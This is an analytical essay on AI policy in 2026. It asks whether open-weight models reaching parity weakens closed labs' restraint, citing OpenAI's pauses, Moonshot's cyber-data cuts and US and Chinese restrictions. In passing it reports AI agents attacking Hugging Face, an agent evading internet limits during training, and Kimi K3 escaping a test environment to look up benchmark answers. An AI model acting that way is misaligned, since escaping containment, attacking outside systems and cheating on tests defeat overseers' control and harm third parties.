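OpenAI slowed down several times after Moonshot published the K3 weights on 27 July 2026, which suggests that parity does not make labs abandon restraint. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent got around the internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September, OpenAI paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools.

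On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. This all happened within nine weeks of the K3 release.

These decisions count against a simple version of the argument, but they don't test whether a lab would hold back a model that works well but would help criminals. OpenAI was dealing with agents it couldn't control, which would have been a problem even without competitors. An unreliable agent can attack a customer's systems or lose the customer's data, and OpenAI would be responsible. A lab has less to gain from holding back a model that works, so parity should weaken that kind of restraint first.

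The delays also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's business. It was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by 25 November, so customers waited less than two extra months and got a better Astra than the one OpenAI had planned. It had also released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September at half the previous model's price. OpenAI could hold back its most expensive model, which faced little competition from open-weight models, while competing hard for customers who might otherwise have chosen Kimi.

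OpenAI has also restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has full access. This kind of restriction costs much less revenue than withholding the whole model. Open-weight models trail closed ones most clearly in cyber, so the restriction delays wide access to these abilities for longer than a similar restriction on mathematics or web design would.

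In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He proposed outside evaluators inside labs, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. A lab can admit evaluators without losing its lead, but a lab that slowed down alone would probably lose some of it, which is why Amodei wants others to join in.

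An agreement between American closed labs would leave out Moonshot and DeepSeek, which would catch up faster if the leaders slowed down. In an earlier post, Amodei wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested safety tests for all powerful models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Testing an open-weight model is most useful before release, so it would need cooperation from the developer or its government.

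### Moonshot's cyber cuts

Open-weight developers can show restraint too. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks. The Indian Express quoted the company as saying it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which models find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

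| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Better general programming probably explains much of that increase, since exploiting software depends largely on understanding code. If so, removing cyber material can slow the growth of cyber skills but can't stop it while a developer keeps improving its model's programming.

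Nobody had independently verified these scores by late October. Outsiders have been able to test the released model through Moonshot's service since 23 October and on their own machines since 4 November, but to measure the reduction they would also need the version without the cuts. They would have to build their own tasks too, because Moonshot's test is internal.

If a developer cuts a dangerous subject from a model's training data, further training could probably restore some of the missing skill. But the model would have to learn the subject from scratch, whereas an ordinary safeguard only teaches a model to refuse requests it is able to carry out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained without certain dangerous biology texts resisted learning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

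K3.1 Pro is a less favourable case. Moonshot AI made it by training K3 further, so it started with whatever K3 already knew about attacking software. The cuts could keep new material out of the later training but probably removed little of what K3 had already learned. The released model also still solves most of the tasks, so anyone trying to improve it would have a strong starting point. The amount of work needed is unknown and would depend on the skill and computing power of whoever tried.

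Moonshot may have made the cuts for several reasons. K3 had drawn criticism in August, when it escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the K3.1 Pro launch, China also proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI. Moonshot could hardly have retrained the model in a week, but it may have known about the proposal in advance. Chinese departments had been consulting companies on the rules since the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

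### The American debate

The American government's harshest restriction on a model in 2026 applied to a closed lab, Anthropic. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A similar order would have done little to restrict an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

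The Commerce Department circulated draft rules on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2025, but the administration dropped them because some officials feared regulation would slow American innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. K3 revived the idea a year later. One proposal would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures.

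The White House also considered sanctions on the developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against them. The administration backed off for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive. Both sides had money at stake, since restrictions would protect the closed labs from cheap competitors, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

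The main arguments for restricting Chinese models are the risk of depending on them and the risk of hidden faults. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China compared the models to Huawei network equipment in a report published on 20 November. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and good enough, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. The same concern applies to every model with secret training data.

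Misuse is a weaker reason for an American ban on Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* points out that criminals and foreign governments could still download the weights, while American defenders would lose access to useful tools. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist quoted in the article, warned that scaring off the large cloud companies would drive startups to "sketchier providers". He expected the government to create just enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models.

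Parity has also become an argument against regulating American labs. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said after K3's launch that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive rules, according to NDTV. His argument applies the race model's logic to countries and has the same weakness. Rules that delay a dangerous model for two months use up a larger share of a short lead, but rules on testing or security may barely reduce it.

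### Measures in the United States

The American government has adopted much narrower restrictions than those proposed. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June, while Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says the order took effect on 24 July. The department published the order on 20 October. Contractors that find DeepSeek products in their work for these agencies have three business days to report them.

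The department's main objection was that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China. That concern doesn't apply to a copy of the weights running in Virginia, but the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower. Private companies can still use DeepSeek's models for other work, and none of the orders covers Moonshot or Alibaba.

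The November House report goes further and recommends banning Chinese models from all federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The recommendations come from two Republican committee chairmen, and agencies don't have to follow them.

A rule of 16 November is more likely to affect parity itself, although it doesn't mention weights. Data centres outside the United States that serve Chinese companies must now identify who uses their advanced American chips. Exporters also need additional licences to sell such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule can't affect models Chinese labs have already trained, but if it works, they will find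 it harder to rent computing power for their next ones.

### Measures in China

China can more easily stop a Chinese open-weight release because it can act before anyone has downloaded the model. One reason its Commerce Ministry gave for the export controls proposed on 16 October was the risk that malicious groups could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times.

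The draft doesn't make clear which models would need an export licence. ChinaTalk reads it as covering any model that passes just one of the thresholds for training compute, size and ranking. The Straits Times also mentions training on "important data", which is data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. On ChinaTalk's reading, no Chinese model would yet pass the compute threshold, because the largest Chinese training runs had used only about a fifth of the required amount. Four Chinese models had already passed the size threshold.

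DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the interim registration and the procedures for open-sourcing models by 22 October, six days after the requirement began, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited by The Business Times. At that speed, registration could not have delayed their releases much.

The draft may even have encouraged developers to publish sooner. It exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk expects will give companies a reason to release their largest models before the final rules take effect. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro during the public consultation, which ran until 15 November, according to Shivam. However, it had promised the weights of K3 on a similar schedule before the draft existed.
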